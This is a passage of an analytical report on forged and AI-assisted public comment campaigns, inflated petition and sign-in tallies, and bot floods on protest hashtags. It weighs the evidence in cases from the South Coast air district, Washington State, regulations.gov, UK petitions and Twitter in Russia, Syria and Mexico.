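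Fan and Yao's results apply more to individually written comments than to campaigns, because form letters often could not be analysed in this way. The results are consistent with a study by Love, which Fan and Yao cite, of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. It found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no corresponding change in the binding text. However, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites research by Yackee and colleagues showing that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, and that businesses have disproportionate influence.

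These studies suggest that large numbers of similar letters seldom change the text of a rule. They are more useful to an agency that has to defend one. Brookings describes an EPA official who told a Republican-led House committee in 2011 that a clean air rule had "tremendous public support", citing more than 800,000 comments. About two-thirds of them came from campaigns. The broadband industry wanted the same kind of political cover for Pai, and forged comments can provide it as long as nobody checks whether they are real.

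### What the Administrative Conference recommended

Six weeks after James published her findings, the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted its final recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) treats the three as separate problems. Mass comments are mainly a burden to process, though the Conference stressed that wide participation is welcome. Computer-generated comments are hard to tell from human ones, and it is unclear whether they come from "interested persons", as the statute requires. Falsely attributed comments can mislead an agency, harm the people named and break criminal law.

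In nonbinding recommendations, the Conference called for shared software that groups identical or nearly identical mass comments, and suggested that organisers could send one letter with many signatures. It also said agencies should label comments they know to be computer-generated and let people request the removal of comments falsely submitted in their names, even after the deadline.

These measures would have dealt with only part of the 2017 flood. Grouping software would have reduced the reading, but it cannot show whether a signatory agreed. The Conference also advised agencies to check that commenters are human, for example with the puzzles many websites use. Such a check would have hindered the student's software if it had covered every way of submitting comments, but it would not have exposed a person submitting a letter under a stolen name. Removal on request depends on victims finding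 out that their names were used, which Kenneth Langsam could not do.

The Conference also wanted agencies that display only one copy of a form letter to keep counting every copy in the total they report. That is fair to the people who signed, but it preserves the number that officials quote to Congress. A footnote leaves open how much weight, if any, agencies should give that number.

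## What is known about the AI-written comment campaigns of 2025 and 2026?

The flood that has drawn the most attention since the Administrative Conference published its advice for federal agencies reached a regional agency, the South Coast Air Quality Management District. The district regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to move homes from gas heaters to electric ones, and its board voted the plan down in June 2025. Journalists and campaigners have since described the emails as AI-written, as forged, and as the reason the plan failed. The evidence for each of these claims is different.

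### The Southern California heater rules

Gas furnaces and water heaters emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The district's October 2024 draft rules would have required all heaters installed in new buildings to be zero-emission by 2026, and those installed in existing buildings to be zero-emission a few years later. Staff later replaced this requirement with sales targets. Zero-emission models would have had to make up 30% of a manufacturer's sales from 2027, 50% from 2029 and 90% by 2036. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, manufacturers would also have paid $100 for each gas furnace and $50 for each gas water heater sold within the targets, and $500 and $250 for each one beyond them. Residents could still have bought gas heaters, though probably at a higher price.

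The softer version would have cut nitrogen oxides by 6 tons a day instead of 10. The district still expected it to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* (2025) describes the campaign that preceded these changes. SoCalGas, the country's largest gas utility, and a business group called BizFed urged mayors and councils to object to the rules. A consultant working for BizFed drafted a letter, and the cities of Lake Forest and Loma Linda and a council of Orange County governments sent nearly identical versions on their own letterheads. The board postponed its hearing from December 2024 to June 2025. Shortly before the vote, the rules had drawn more than 12,500 comments. Staff reported that many of the letters opposing the rules contained errors, such as the claim that homeowners would have to switch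 to all-electric appliances.

The emails came from a related effort by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant. Klink hired CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that sells software for organising letters to officials and advertises itself as AI-powered. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas. He did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had paid for the campaign.

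South Coast AQMD's *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121* records that on June 6, 2025, the board voted 7–5 against the rules. The older, weaker versions therefore remain in force. Members then voted 7–4 to consider less strict options.

That August, Klink praised CiviClick in a sponsored article in *Campaigns & Elections*, a trade magazine for political consultants. The Los Angeles Times investigated the emails through public records requests and published its findings in February 2026. Government Technology carries the full text under the title *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

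Environmental groups, including California Environmental Voters, responded by asking the state attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney, Nathan Hochman, to investigate whether anyone committed fraud or identity theft. Twenty-two state and local elected officials made a similar request in March to Bonta and four district attorneys. Also in March, the journalist Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that nobody had opened a formal investigation. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, from June 2026, still mentions calls for an investigation but no actual investigation.

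### Did a machine write the emails?

CiviClick's website offers AI tools that write custom letters, so a campaign doesn't have to send thousands of identical ones. But its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is "highly skeptical" of the denial. Clevinger has an obvious interest in denying it, but nobody has published evidence that contradicts him.

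The district's staff found that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. A language model could make that mistake, but so could a mail merge that put Nastri's name into a letter meant for a politician who had opposed the rule. Several emails also came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. CiviClick sends letters on behalf of others, so the shared address is not evidence of who wrote them. Staff also examined the emails' language and metadata (technical details such as the sending address) and judged them suspect, but the district did not conclude that they were AI-generated.

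The Los Angeles Times wrote that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, but much of the coverage has been less careful. The headline in Government Technology calls the comments AI-generated, as does Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, which puts their number at more than 20,000.

Outsiders can't easily check this. Kao could analyse the net neutrality comments because the FCC had published them. South Coast AQMD's web page of letters about the heater rules has only about 850 letters in the bundles marked "in opposition", some 4% of the number that CiviClick says it delivered. Someone with the whole set could at least look for a shared template, and finding one would favour the mail merge explanation.

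### Did the named senders agree?

Clevinger says the company contacted "over half-a-million people in the region from our database of advocates", and that this work, which he called grueling, produced more than 20,000 messages. If each person sent one, about 4% of those contacted took part. That rate is not obviously impossible, since a database of advocates should contain people who like writing to officials.

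The contractors in the 2017 net neutrality campaign were also supposed to invite people to comment, but copied their names instead. To learn whether that happened here, an investigator would need CiviClick's records of whom it contacted, who agreed, and when. Journalists can request an agency's emails under public records law, but they can't demand a private company's files. The best argument for a formal inquiry is that a prosecutor can.

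In the only direct test so far, the district's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent or authorised them. Five replied, of whom two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the emails. The district said this was too few replies to judge the whole batch.

The small sample supports that caution. Three denials out of five is 60%, but if the five were a random sample of the named senders, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true shares that fit such a result) runs from about 15% to 95%. For 20,000 emails, that is between about 3,000 and 19,000 forgeries. If all 172 people had replied in the same proportions, the interval would have narrowed to between about 52% and 67%.

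Even the wide interval holds only if the five people who replied are typical, and they probably aren't. Someone who learns that a stranger has used her name has a strong reason to reply, while someone who did send the email may see no point in confirming it. If deniers were three times as likely to reply as genuine senders, we would expect three denials in five replies even if only a third of the emails were forged.

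The bias could also run the other way, because invented people can't reply, and neither can real people if the forger supplied a false email address. If genuine senders were three times as likely to reply, the same result would suggest that 82% were forged. Without assumptions about the 167 people who didn't reply, the answers show only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 didn't agree.

The way staff picked the 172 may also have skewed the results. According to Planning Magazine, they had reviewed the emails and found them suspect before contacting anyone. If they started with the emails that looked worst, the replies would overstate the share of forgeries in the rest, even if everyone had answered.

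The three denials are still serious. Unless those people forgot that they had filled in a form, somebody used their names without permission. But the denials are evidence of only three forgeries, and the claim that there were thousands depends on guesses about everyone else.

### Did the emails change the vote?

The number of comments may matter more to this board than to the Environmental Protection Agency, which seldom changed a rule to suit a mass campaign, because the board's members include mayors, council members and county supervisors who have to win elections, and most items on its agenda attract only a handful of comments. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said they "made a massive difference in turning the tide", though he was advertising the campaign at the time.

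The board members also faced pressure from many other sources. Klink told the Los Angeles Times that the emails were part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Two days before the vote, Antonio Villaraigosa, a Democratic candidate for governor, asked the board to reject the rules, according to San Diego Voice & Viewpoint. Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, threatened to sue. His threat had some credibility because in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, and trade groups were already suing the district over a related rule for large boilers.

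More than 200 people on both sides signed up to speak at the hearing. Evan George of UCLA watched all six hours and wrote in Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) that he thought several of the members who voted no either believed misleading claims about a gas ban or lacked the courage to correct them.

The members' own explanations were mostly about cost. Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, said that Californians were struggling and that she wished the rules were "more carrot than stick". Supervisor V. Manuel Perez cited the burden on homeowners and small businesses in a statement from his office, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025). He had also told the meeting that no city council in the Coachella Valley supported the rules. Carlos Rodriguez of Yorba Linda came closest to mentioning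 the emails when he said that some constituents were "ready to run him out of town", though he may have meant people he had met in person.

The rules would have passed only if two of the seven opponents had switched, because one changed vote would have produced a 6–6 tie. The 20,000 emails could plausibly have tipped two local politicians who were already wavering, but nobody has shown that they did. Even if all the emails were genuine, a board member would have been wrong to treat them as a poll, because 20,000 people are about 0.12% of the population the district serves.

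If the emails did matter, they worked by giving members an impression of public opinion. They did not block the board, which held its hearing and voted on the scheduled day. The emails damaged the comment process afterwards, when people learned that some might be forged. Plummer told Planning Magazine that the more AI comments agencies receive, the less credible all comments become. This includes comments from the two people who confirmed their emails and from Plummer's own supporters.

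### The Bay Area, North Carolina and Ohio

Evidence of forgery is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, although the campaign there seems to have been much smaller. The Bay Area Air District covers nine counties and adopted its own standards for new heaters in 2023. According to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), members of the district's board received emails demanding that the agency study the economic effects of air rules, which the law already requires. The Common Sense Coalition sent the emails through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. The Bay Area Council, a business association whose members include Chevron, backs the coalition.

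The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors the fossil fuel and utility industries, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle then confirmed that at least 10 used the names of people who had not agreed to send them. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

Ten out of 85 is about 12%, which is a minimum because others may not have answered the newspaper's questions. The comparable minimum in Southern California is three out of 172, or less than 2%. The difference may come from how hard someone looked, because a reporter who keeps trying to reach people will find more forgeries than an agency that writes to them and waits. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the text in either case.

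Eighty-five emails would not overwhelm a board's staff. If that was most of the emails sent, the campaign was too small to count as a volume attack and was instead astroturfing with forged signatures. It could still have misled the board. The emails went privately to board members, so residents had no public docket where they might have found their own names.

*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported in October that the group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying the heater standards, which would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The timing is weak evidence that the campaign caused the recommendation, for the same reasons as in Los Angeles. Supporters of the standards were also collecting names. Bay Area Clean Air's *Standard Sign On* invites residents to add theirs and promises to deliver each name and message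 to the board. This is an ordinary mass comment campaign if the signers are real, but a board member who has read about Clewis may wonder whether they are.

Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them and knew nothing about them. E&E News, which covers energy policy, reported this in 2025, and Takemura identifies CiviClick as the platform involved. Neither the total number of emails nor the number of people who confirmed theirs is public, so there is no way to estimate how many were forged.

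Being named in two disputes looks bad for CiviClick, but it doesn't show who forged anything, since the forgers in 2017 were contractors rather than the organisers.

*Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes apparently fake comments in Ohio that promote fossil fuels and attack renewable energy. Some carry the names of people who never authorised them, and others carry names that seem to be invented. State regulators have done little about it, which worries Common Cause Ohio, a group that campaigns for accountable government. Contacting the senders, as the district did in Los Angeles, would miss the invented ones. To find those, an agency would have to compare names and addresses with an outside record, such as the voter roll, and look further when an entry is missing.

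In all four American cases, the suspect messages favoured fossil fuels. This may be because such campaigns are common in energy policy. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), reported that energy projects and green regulations had drawn large numbers of comments, often with the help of automation and AI. It may also be because environmental groups and energy reporters uncovered much of the evidence. The net neutrality docket had fakes on both sides, which is a reason to be cautious about generalising from these four cases.

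### Consultations outside the United States

Governments elsewhere report similar surges but fewer accusations of forgery, except in the vaping debate. In *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*, Sarwar (2026) quotes researchers who call their findings the first documented case of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation. According to Planning Magazine, one AI service in the UK lets a resident object to housing projects and automatically sends the objection to every project under review. The resident is real and has consented, but planners receive many letters from one person who may know nothing about most of the sites.

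The broadest evidence comes from Schmitz and colleagues, who screened 2,288 government services in 12 countries for surges in submissions. To qualify, a service needed a plausible way for AI to make submissions easier, signs that submissions had changed, and a public statement by officials or another reputable source that AI was involved. 84 cases qualified, and officials themselves had blamed AI in 58 of them.

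Two of these cases are consultations much like an American comment docket. Japan's government invites public comments on its Strategic Energy Plan, and German authorities invite them on environmental impact assessments, which examine a project's likely effects before it goes ahead. Schmitz and colleagues classify both cases as quantitative and qualitative flooding. Officials in both countries responded by dismissing submissions in batches, and Japan also blocked some internet addresses.

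Schmitz and colleagues say that these responses appear to have relieved the strain. They also judge the strain across their dataset to be modest compared with that of earlier mass comment campaigns in the United States. This suggests that exhaustion is a smaller danger than the size of the surges might imply, at least for an authority that is allowed to set submissions aside in bulk. A US agency has less freedom to do this because it must answer significant comments.

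The dataset can't show how much of either surge AI caused. It relies on public attributions to AI, only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Attributions are especially weak evidence in consultations on disputed energy plans or building projects, where officials may find it convenient to blame AI for many of the objections.

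Schmitz and colleagues also did not measure the harm done by the batch dismissals. Most of the surges they collected were in good faith, so some of the discarded submissions probably came from residents who had asked a chatbot to help them express their views. If only one of those submissions mentioned a real flaw in a project, dismissing the batch would have hidden that flaw as thoroughly as a flood of messages would.

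## How are petitions and public tallies inflated?

A petition or sign-in list produces a total, and each entry adds one to it regardless of how much time the sender spent. Someone who wants to inflate the total therefore doesn't need convincing text, only a supply of names or some way to change the number itself. Discarding entries also loses no arguments, whereas an authority that discards a batch of comments may lose an argument it needed.

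Inflating a tally makes it poor evidence of what people want. It doesn't create a reading backlog, because a computer adds up the entries. Software like Kao's, which groups similar letters, can't do much with entries that consist of a name and a choice between "pro" and "con".

### The counter on regulations.gov

The flaw in the regulations.gov counter came from one question on the comment form. Commenters who attached a file had to state whether it contained comments from more than one person and, if so, from how many. This presumably suited organisations that upload their members' letters together. But the box accepted any number from 1 to 999,999, and the site added that number to its total whether or not it matched the file.

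For their test, Marcum and Haddad made a single submission with 999,999 in that box. Their *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) describes the test but is mainly about a more prominent docket. In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed rules for federal grants that would, among other things, let political appointees decide which research gets money. Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments* put the count at more than 98,900 on July 9. When the comment period closed four days later, the count was 496,769, according to McKenzie's *Proposed Grantmaking Reforms Prompt Huge, Negative Response* (2026). The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group that opposed the rule, described "a national wave of nearly 500,000 comments" in Koeppel's *What happens now that comments have been submitted* (2026). Marcum and Haddad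 name the New York Times among the outlets that reported 500,000.

In October the site still showed 496,606 comments received, but OMB had posted only 164,654. The gap of about 332,000 isn't necessarily fraud, because agencies hold some comments back and some of the large numbers may have come from groups that really had collected that many letters. Nobody has established who entered which numbers. Without a reliable total, even the people who exposed the flaw guessed in July that the true figure was close to the 50,000 or so comments already public, when it was more than three times as high.

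The inflated number made the rule's opponents easier to dismiss. The docket was large even without the inflation, and McKenzie cites an analysis that found about 95% of the published comments opposed the rule. But an official who wanted to play this down could correctly point out that two-thirds of the reported comments did not appear in the docket.

Marcum and Haddad later compared the number of comments received with the number posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. Most matched closely. But a maintenance order for a single Airbus Canada aircraft model showed 656,575 comments received and 4 posted, and a Copyright Office rule about payments showed 91,510 received and none posted. It is hard to see who would gain from flooding either, so an error or a prank is at least as likely as an attempt to manipulate the process. Large gaps can also be innocent, since the Environmental Protection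 Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4 and relabelled the total six days later. It did not correct the old figures, so the test docket still showed over a million comments in October.

In a reply to the July post, a reader who linked to Judge-Lord's research argued that without a bulk upload option, groups will send their members to the site one by one, and more genuine comments will get lost. The reader described auditing every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and said none of the inflated numbers came from legitimate organisations, which don't want an agency to catch them lying. The reader suggested letting only official organisations upload in bulk, perhaps after giving a tax number. Officials would then at least know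 whom to ask about a suspicious total.

### Washington's income tax sign-ins

In Washington State, anyone can register as "pro" or "con" on a bill through the legislature's website before a committee hearing, without testifying. People enter a name, an address and contact details. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) found no apparent check that these details are accurate, though the page had a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software.

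In February 2026 Washington's legislature was considering a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. Over 61,000 people signed in against the tax for its Senate hearing and about 19,000 signed in to support it, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026). The previous Senate record, from 2025, was about 45,000. By February 23, the day before the House Finance Committee's hearing, more than 100,000 people had signed in as "con" and fewer than 10,000 as "pro" or "other". The Washington Senate Republican Caucus' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* (2026) credited a grassroots call to action, which the party had helped to spread.

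That day Invest in Washington Now, a group campaigning for the tax, published *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names*. More than 100 people had confirmed that someone signed them in as opponents without their permission. They included Victoria Hunt, a state senator who co-sponsored the bill, and Adam Glickman, a union official whose entry was submitted at 4:32 a.m. while he was asleep. The group also counted 15,573 duplicate entries on the Senate list and 22,251 on the House list, with some names appearing 50 or 100 times.

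The evidence of impersonation is good because the victims are real people who complained in public, but there are very few of them. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* reports that nearly 200 people had contacted the committee, which is less than 0.2% of the list. Signing in the bill's own sponsor is also an odd way to pad a total, since she was sure to object. Nobody has publicly identified the culprit, who may have wanted to annoy the tax's supporters or discredit the list.

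The duplicates got the bigger headlines. Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* (2026) combined the two lists and counted every duplicate as a fake. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, wrote that the campaign appeared to be the first driven by an AI-backed system. GeekWire reported that Invest in Washington Now had pointed to possible automated sign-in tools. That is a much weaker claim, because a short script can fill in a sign-in form without a language model writing any text.

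Many duplicate entries may not be fake. *Duplicates Are Not the Problem*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, explains that the form didn't confirm that an entry had gone through, so people would naturally submit again. Other duplicates come from different people with the same name, but shared names can't explain the extreme cases. The blogger estimates that about 800 of Washington's 7.8 million residents are called John Smith, so a list of 100,000 residents should contain about ten of them, not 50 or 100.

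### Did the opposition survive the duplicates?

Republican Representative Chris Corry responded that just over 100,000 people had signed in against the tax with unique email addresses, according to Citizen Portal's *GOP leaders decry proposed income tax, point to disputed sign-in irregularities* (2026), an AI-written summary of a press briefing. Let's Go Washington, which campaigned against the tax, said it had independently verified 101,062 of the 115,028 opponents on the House list. KVI (2026), a talk-radio station, reported that figure without explaining the method.

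A unique email address shows only that nobody entered the same address twice. It could be made up if nobody has received a reply from it. Counting duplicates catches impatient citizens who submit twice as well as careless cheats, but a cheat who invents a new name and email address each time would pass both tests.

Senate Republicans also checked a little over 5,000 names and found about 450 duplicates, or 9%, on both sides. If they compared those names only with one another, they would have missed most duplicates, because the second copy of a name would usually be elsewhere on the list.

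*The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), an earlier post on Unmitigated Risk, is the most thorough public analysis. It covers all 123,289 House sign-ins recorded by the evening of February 23. The blogger is independent of the two campaigns but has little sympathy for the way Democrats passed the bill. Removing repeated names cut "con" sign-ins from about 110,000 to 91,000 and "pro" sign-ins from about 10,000 to 9,000. The ratio stayed at about ten to one, so duplicates did not create the margin.

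The blogger also argued that the "pro" side looked more suspicious. There were 934 sign-ins for the tax between 1 and 6 a.m. on February 20, at a steady rate of nearly 190 an hour, and no name appeared twice. The blogger expected about 86% of these names to appear in daytime sign-ins too, but only 13.6% did.

That expectation is wrong because a supporter who signs in at 2 a.m. has no reason to sign in again during the day. The blogger got the 86% by drawing names at random from the whole list, which consists mostly of daytime names, so the figure was bound to be high. The opponents who signed in overnight failed the same test on all five nights, which suggests a faulty test rather than fraud on both sides.

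The lack of repeated names is better evidence, though weaker than the post claims. The blogger expected about 60 repeats, assuming that overnight supporters shared the small pool of names seen in the daytime. But supporters can come from anywhere in the state, and a random group of 934 residents has less than a 10% chance of including a John Smith. Double submissions are a likelier source of repeats. Roughly a tenth of all "pro" entries repeated a name, so finding none among 934 is odd. A paid crew working through a prepared list would explain both the lack of repeats and the overnight timing, but outsiders can't test this because the public data include no internet addresses.

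The CAPTCHA would not have stopped such a crew either, because its members are human. The blogger cites prices of $1 to $3 per 1,000 submissions for people who solve these tests by hand. At that rate, buying all 37,824 alleged duplicates would have cost about $40 to $115. The broadband industry paid 49 cents for each fake comment in 2017, and had to supply some text.

The blogger's analysis can't confirm a result the way an election audit can, although the blogger compares the two. An auditor doesn't need to check every ballot, but does have ballots from registered voters to compare with the count. The blogger has only the list, on which a well-made fake looks like any other entry.

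Even an accurate list would not measure public opinion. The 90,000 opponents are about 1.6% of registered voters. Krieg's *Republicans Brag About 100k "Con" Sign Ins For Millionaires Tax* cites a poll in which 61% of Washingtonians supported the tax. If the poll and the list were both accurate, opponents would have been more than 15 times as likely as supporters to sign in. The blog post *The Signal They Chose to Ignore* says nobody has explained what would cause even a tenfold difference.

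A fairly ordinary explanation for the lopsided tally is that one side was much better organised. The 2025 record was also almost entirely "con". Opponents of the income tax outnumbered supporters by about three to one at the Senate hearing and ten to one less than three weeks later, and opinions probably didn't change that fast. Still, opponents had good reason to distrust the polls, since Washington voters had rejected income and corporate taxes ten times in a century.

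### What officials did about it

The House's chief clerk, Bernard Dean, confirmed an investigation and promised improvements to the system. The attorney general's office said only that it had received a letter and needed to review it. According to Citizen Portal's *Legislative leaders say investigation underway after alleged automated sign‑ins* (2026), Speaker Laurie Jinkins said around February 25 that the inquiry was far from over. Investigators still had to find out whether people had made the false entries by hand, paid for them or used software. Legislative leaders hoped for a technical fix before the next session but worried that strict identity checks would keep the public out. No findings have emerged since.

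The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6346* (2026) records nine committee members in favour of the tax and five against, with one making no recommendation. The governor still signed it on March 30, according to the Washington Association of Wheat Growers' *Governor signs budgets, millionaires tax* (2026). Senator Manka Dhingra had said that sign-ins were "not really helping us make decisions", and Jinkins said she always warned members to focus less on the numbers. If they meant it, the inflated sign-in counts had little influence on the vote.

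The manipulation hurt the bill's genuine opponents. In the Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax*, Berg, the committee's chair, told the culprits that they had "called into question every sign in on this bill." Some people had added remarks such as "definitely not a bot" beside their names, but a bot could add the same remarks.

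### What petition sites can check

The UK Parliament's petition site has long asked for more than Washington's form did. Signers give a name, an email address and, if they live in Britain, a postcode, and a signature counts only after the signer clicks an emailed link. The government responds to petitions with 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers those with 100,000 for debate.

After the June 2016 vote to leave the European Union, a petition for a second referendum passed four million signatures. The House of Commons Petitions Committee removed about 77,000 of them as fraudulent. The site publishes signatures by country, and people had noticed that about 39,000 came from Vatican City, which has roughly 800 residents. The removed signatures were only about 2% of the total, so they did not affect whether Parliament would debate the petition. The same number would have carried a petition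 with 30,000 genuine signatures past the threshold for debate.

Email confirmation stops the simplest kind of padding, in which someone types invented addresses into a form. It also protects people whose real address a forger uses, because they receive the confirmation message and can ignore it or complain. But it proves only that somebody controls a mailbox. Even if Washington had required confirmation, an impostor could still have signed Victoria Hunt in using their own email address.

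Location checks work best against careless attackers. If the 77,000 false signatures had carried postcodes spread evenly over Britain's 650 parliamentary constituencies, each constituency would have gained about 118 signatures on top of an average of around 6,000, too few to notice on a map. A site can also compare the claimed location with the internet address, but people can disguise where they are connecting from. The UK site can't simply reject foreign connections, because British citizens overseas can sign.

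Comparing names with a voter roll catches invented people, but it doesn't prove that a real person signed. In a dispute over an online petition in Kentucky to recall a 9.5% property tax increase, the organisers did not deny altering the names, addresses and birthdates that signers had entered (Louisville Public Media, 2020). One of them, Theresa Camoriano, said she was fixing typos and filling gaps with the help of a Republican Party database. That may well be true, but once an organiser has edited entries to agree with a voter database, a match with official records is weaker evidence of what the signer did. Confirming that the person signed would take an identity credential tied to the signer or a call to the person named.

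Paper petitions are also open to fraud. SFist's *Group Filmed Paying $5 Per Signature at Sixth and Mission* (2026) describes a San Francisco video of dozens of people lining up to sign petitions for three campaigns, two of them against a proposed tax on billionaires. The man who filmed it said the collectors let hundreds of people sign without asking for identification, and his caption suggests that people were not signing their own names. As with the contractors in the net neutrality case, fraud by collectors wouldn't show that the campaigns ordered it.

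At $5 each, these signatures cost over a thousand times as much as the online sign-ins the blogger priced. Election officials can also check paper signatures against voter registration records, so campaigns may pay for fakes that don't count. Officials can also trace paper petitions to the person who collected the signatures. When Washington officials reviewed petitions for Initiative 1098, the income tax on high earners that voters rejected in 2010, they found 349 suspect names on 20 sheets from one signature gatherer. The Washington Secretary of State's *SecState* announced that the State Patrol would take over the case.

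## Do floods on hashtags stop people from organising?

Petition signatures and sign-ins go to officials, but protesters use a hashtag mainly to reach one another. Strangers can find each other by searching for an agreed word, and people use it to share the time of a march or the streets that police have closed. A hashtag can also show people that others are interested, especially when it appears on a platform's list of trending topics. This matters because many people will join a protest only if enough others do.

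An attacker can bury the protesters' posts under junk, divert readers to another subject, or have fake accounts repeat the hashtag so often that the platform's spam filter suppresses it. Burying and diverting mostly make it harder for protesters to find each other and follow the news, while triggering the filter hides how many people are taking part.

Trolls can divert attention on sites they don't own, and users often fail to notice, according to Zhang and Sastry's (2025) survey of internet censorship, *Censorship Chokepoints*. This helps explain why so many of the known cases, especially those of 2011 and 2012, took place on Twitter (now X), which the governments concerned could block but not edit. In *Five Incidents, One Theme*, Verkamp and Gupta studied five cases of political spam on Twitter from those years, two in China and one each in Mexico, Russia and Syria.

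### Burying and diverting in Russia and Syria

In December 2011, Russians gathered in Moscow to protest against a disputed parliamentary election. Thomas, Grier and Paxson (2012), in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, used Twitter's internal records to study the flood of tweets that followed. Over two days, 25,860 fake accounts sent 440,793 tweets into 20 hashtags that protesters and their opponents were using. Many of the tweets were gibberish, mixed with political jeers.

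Genuine users sent 876,774 tweets in the same period, so about a third of the total was fake. But the fakes came in bursts, peaking at 1,846 a minute. If genuine tweets were then arriving at their two-day average of about 300 a minute, only about one new tweet in seven was real.

The attackers probably bought the accounts. Patterns in the names and email addresses matched roughly 975,000 other fake accounts, most of which had never posted anything. Nobody has identified the buyer.

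How much junk people saw depended on how they searched. Twitter's real-time search put the newest tweets first, which favours whoever posts most. Its default search favoured popular tweets and those from accounts close to the user's contacts, and it returned 53% fewer bot tweets. People ran about 1.1 million default searches on the attacked tags and 233,000 real-time ones, so most searches had some protection. However, people already in the street need the newest posts most, because they are trying to learn where the police are.

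Thomas and colleagues did not measure turnout. On December 10, a few days after the flood, tens of thousands of people rallied on Moscow's Bolotnaya Square. The bots clearly hadn't stopped people from organising, though the crowd might have been larger without them. Organisers could also use Facebook and the Russian network VKontakte.

A much smaller network tweeted about Syria for much longer. Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2016), in *Dissecting a Social Botnet*, traced 130 accounts that were active for 35 weeks in 2012, until Twitter suspended them. About 15 of these may have belonged to real people who had unwittingly retweeted the bots. The researchers read and classified about 1,000 original tweets from the network, and similar numbers from ordinary users writing in Arabic and in English. Almost 32% of the network's tweets had no clear connection to the civil war, compared with 3% of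 the ordinary Arabic tweets.

Abokhodair and colleagues distinguish two tactics the bots used. Smoke screening hides news of the war behind other news about Syria, such as an announcement that a state film body would produce 25 short films. Misdirection points readers to events elsewhere. For example, the bots put the #Syria tag on updates about Hurricane Sandy approaching New York.

In one of its busiest weeks, the network had 64 core bots, and the typical one tweeted every 1.8 minutes without a break. At that rate they would have produced about 52,000 tweets a day, between a tenth and a third of all the tweets about Syria that the researchers were collecting.

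Few people seem to have retweeted the bots' tweets. Over the 35 weeks, 181 of these tweets reached the weekly list of the 100 most retweeted, but probable humans had retweeted only 15 of them. The rest got there because the bots retweeted one another. One tweet reached fourth place with 1,041 retweets, all from the network. The default search that helped Russian users would therefore have worked less well here if it counted every retweet equally.

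Retweets can't show whether the smoke screen worked, though, because these data would not include a reader who searched #Syria, found film announcements and gave up.

### Turning the spam filter on protesters in Mexico

In November 2014, Mexico's attorney general ended a press conference about 43 missing students by saying he was tired. Protesters turned his words, "ya me cansé", into a hashtag. It became the most active protest hashtag in the history of Twitter in Mexico, according to *On the influence of social bots in online protests* (2016). The paper used software to estimate which accounts were bots, and its preliminary analysis suggests that bots played a critical role in disrupting communication about the protest.

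*Subtle Censorship via Adversarial Fakeness in Kyrgyzstan* (Schwartz and Overdorf, 2019) describes "hashtag poisoning" in Mexico, in which fake accounts repeat an opposition tag until Twitter treats it as spam. Protesters responded by moving to #YaMeCansé2, and then to higher numbers. Each move makes organising harder, because supporters must learn the new tag and the head count restarts from zero. Committed supporters can keep up, but someone who has only heard the original slogan will search for it and find the junk.

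The bot counts in this case are uncertain because the detection tool was built for English. *Socialbots supporting human rights* (Velázquez, Yazdani and Suárez-Serrato, 2018) proposes changes to make the tool suit Spanish tweets. The paper also found that bots had helped to spread a report on human rights abuses at Tanhuato among human users, so a high share of bots under a hashtag does not prove that somebody was attacking it.

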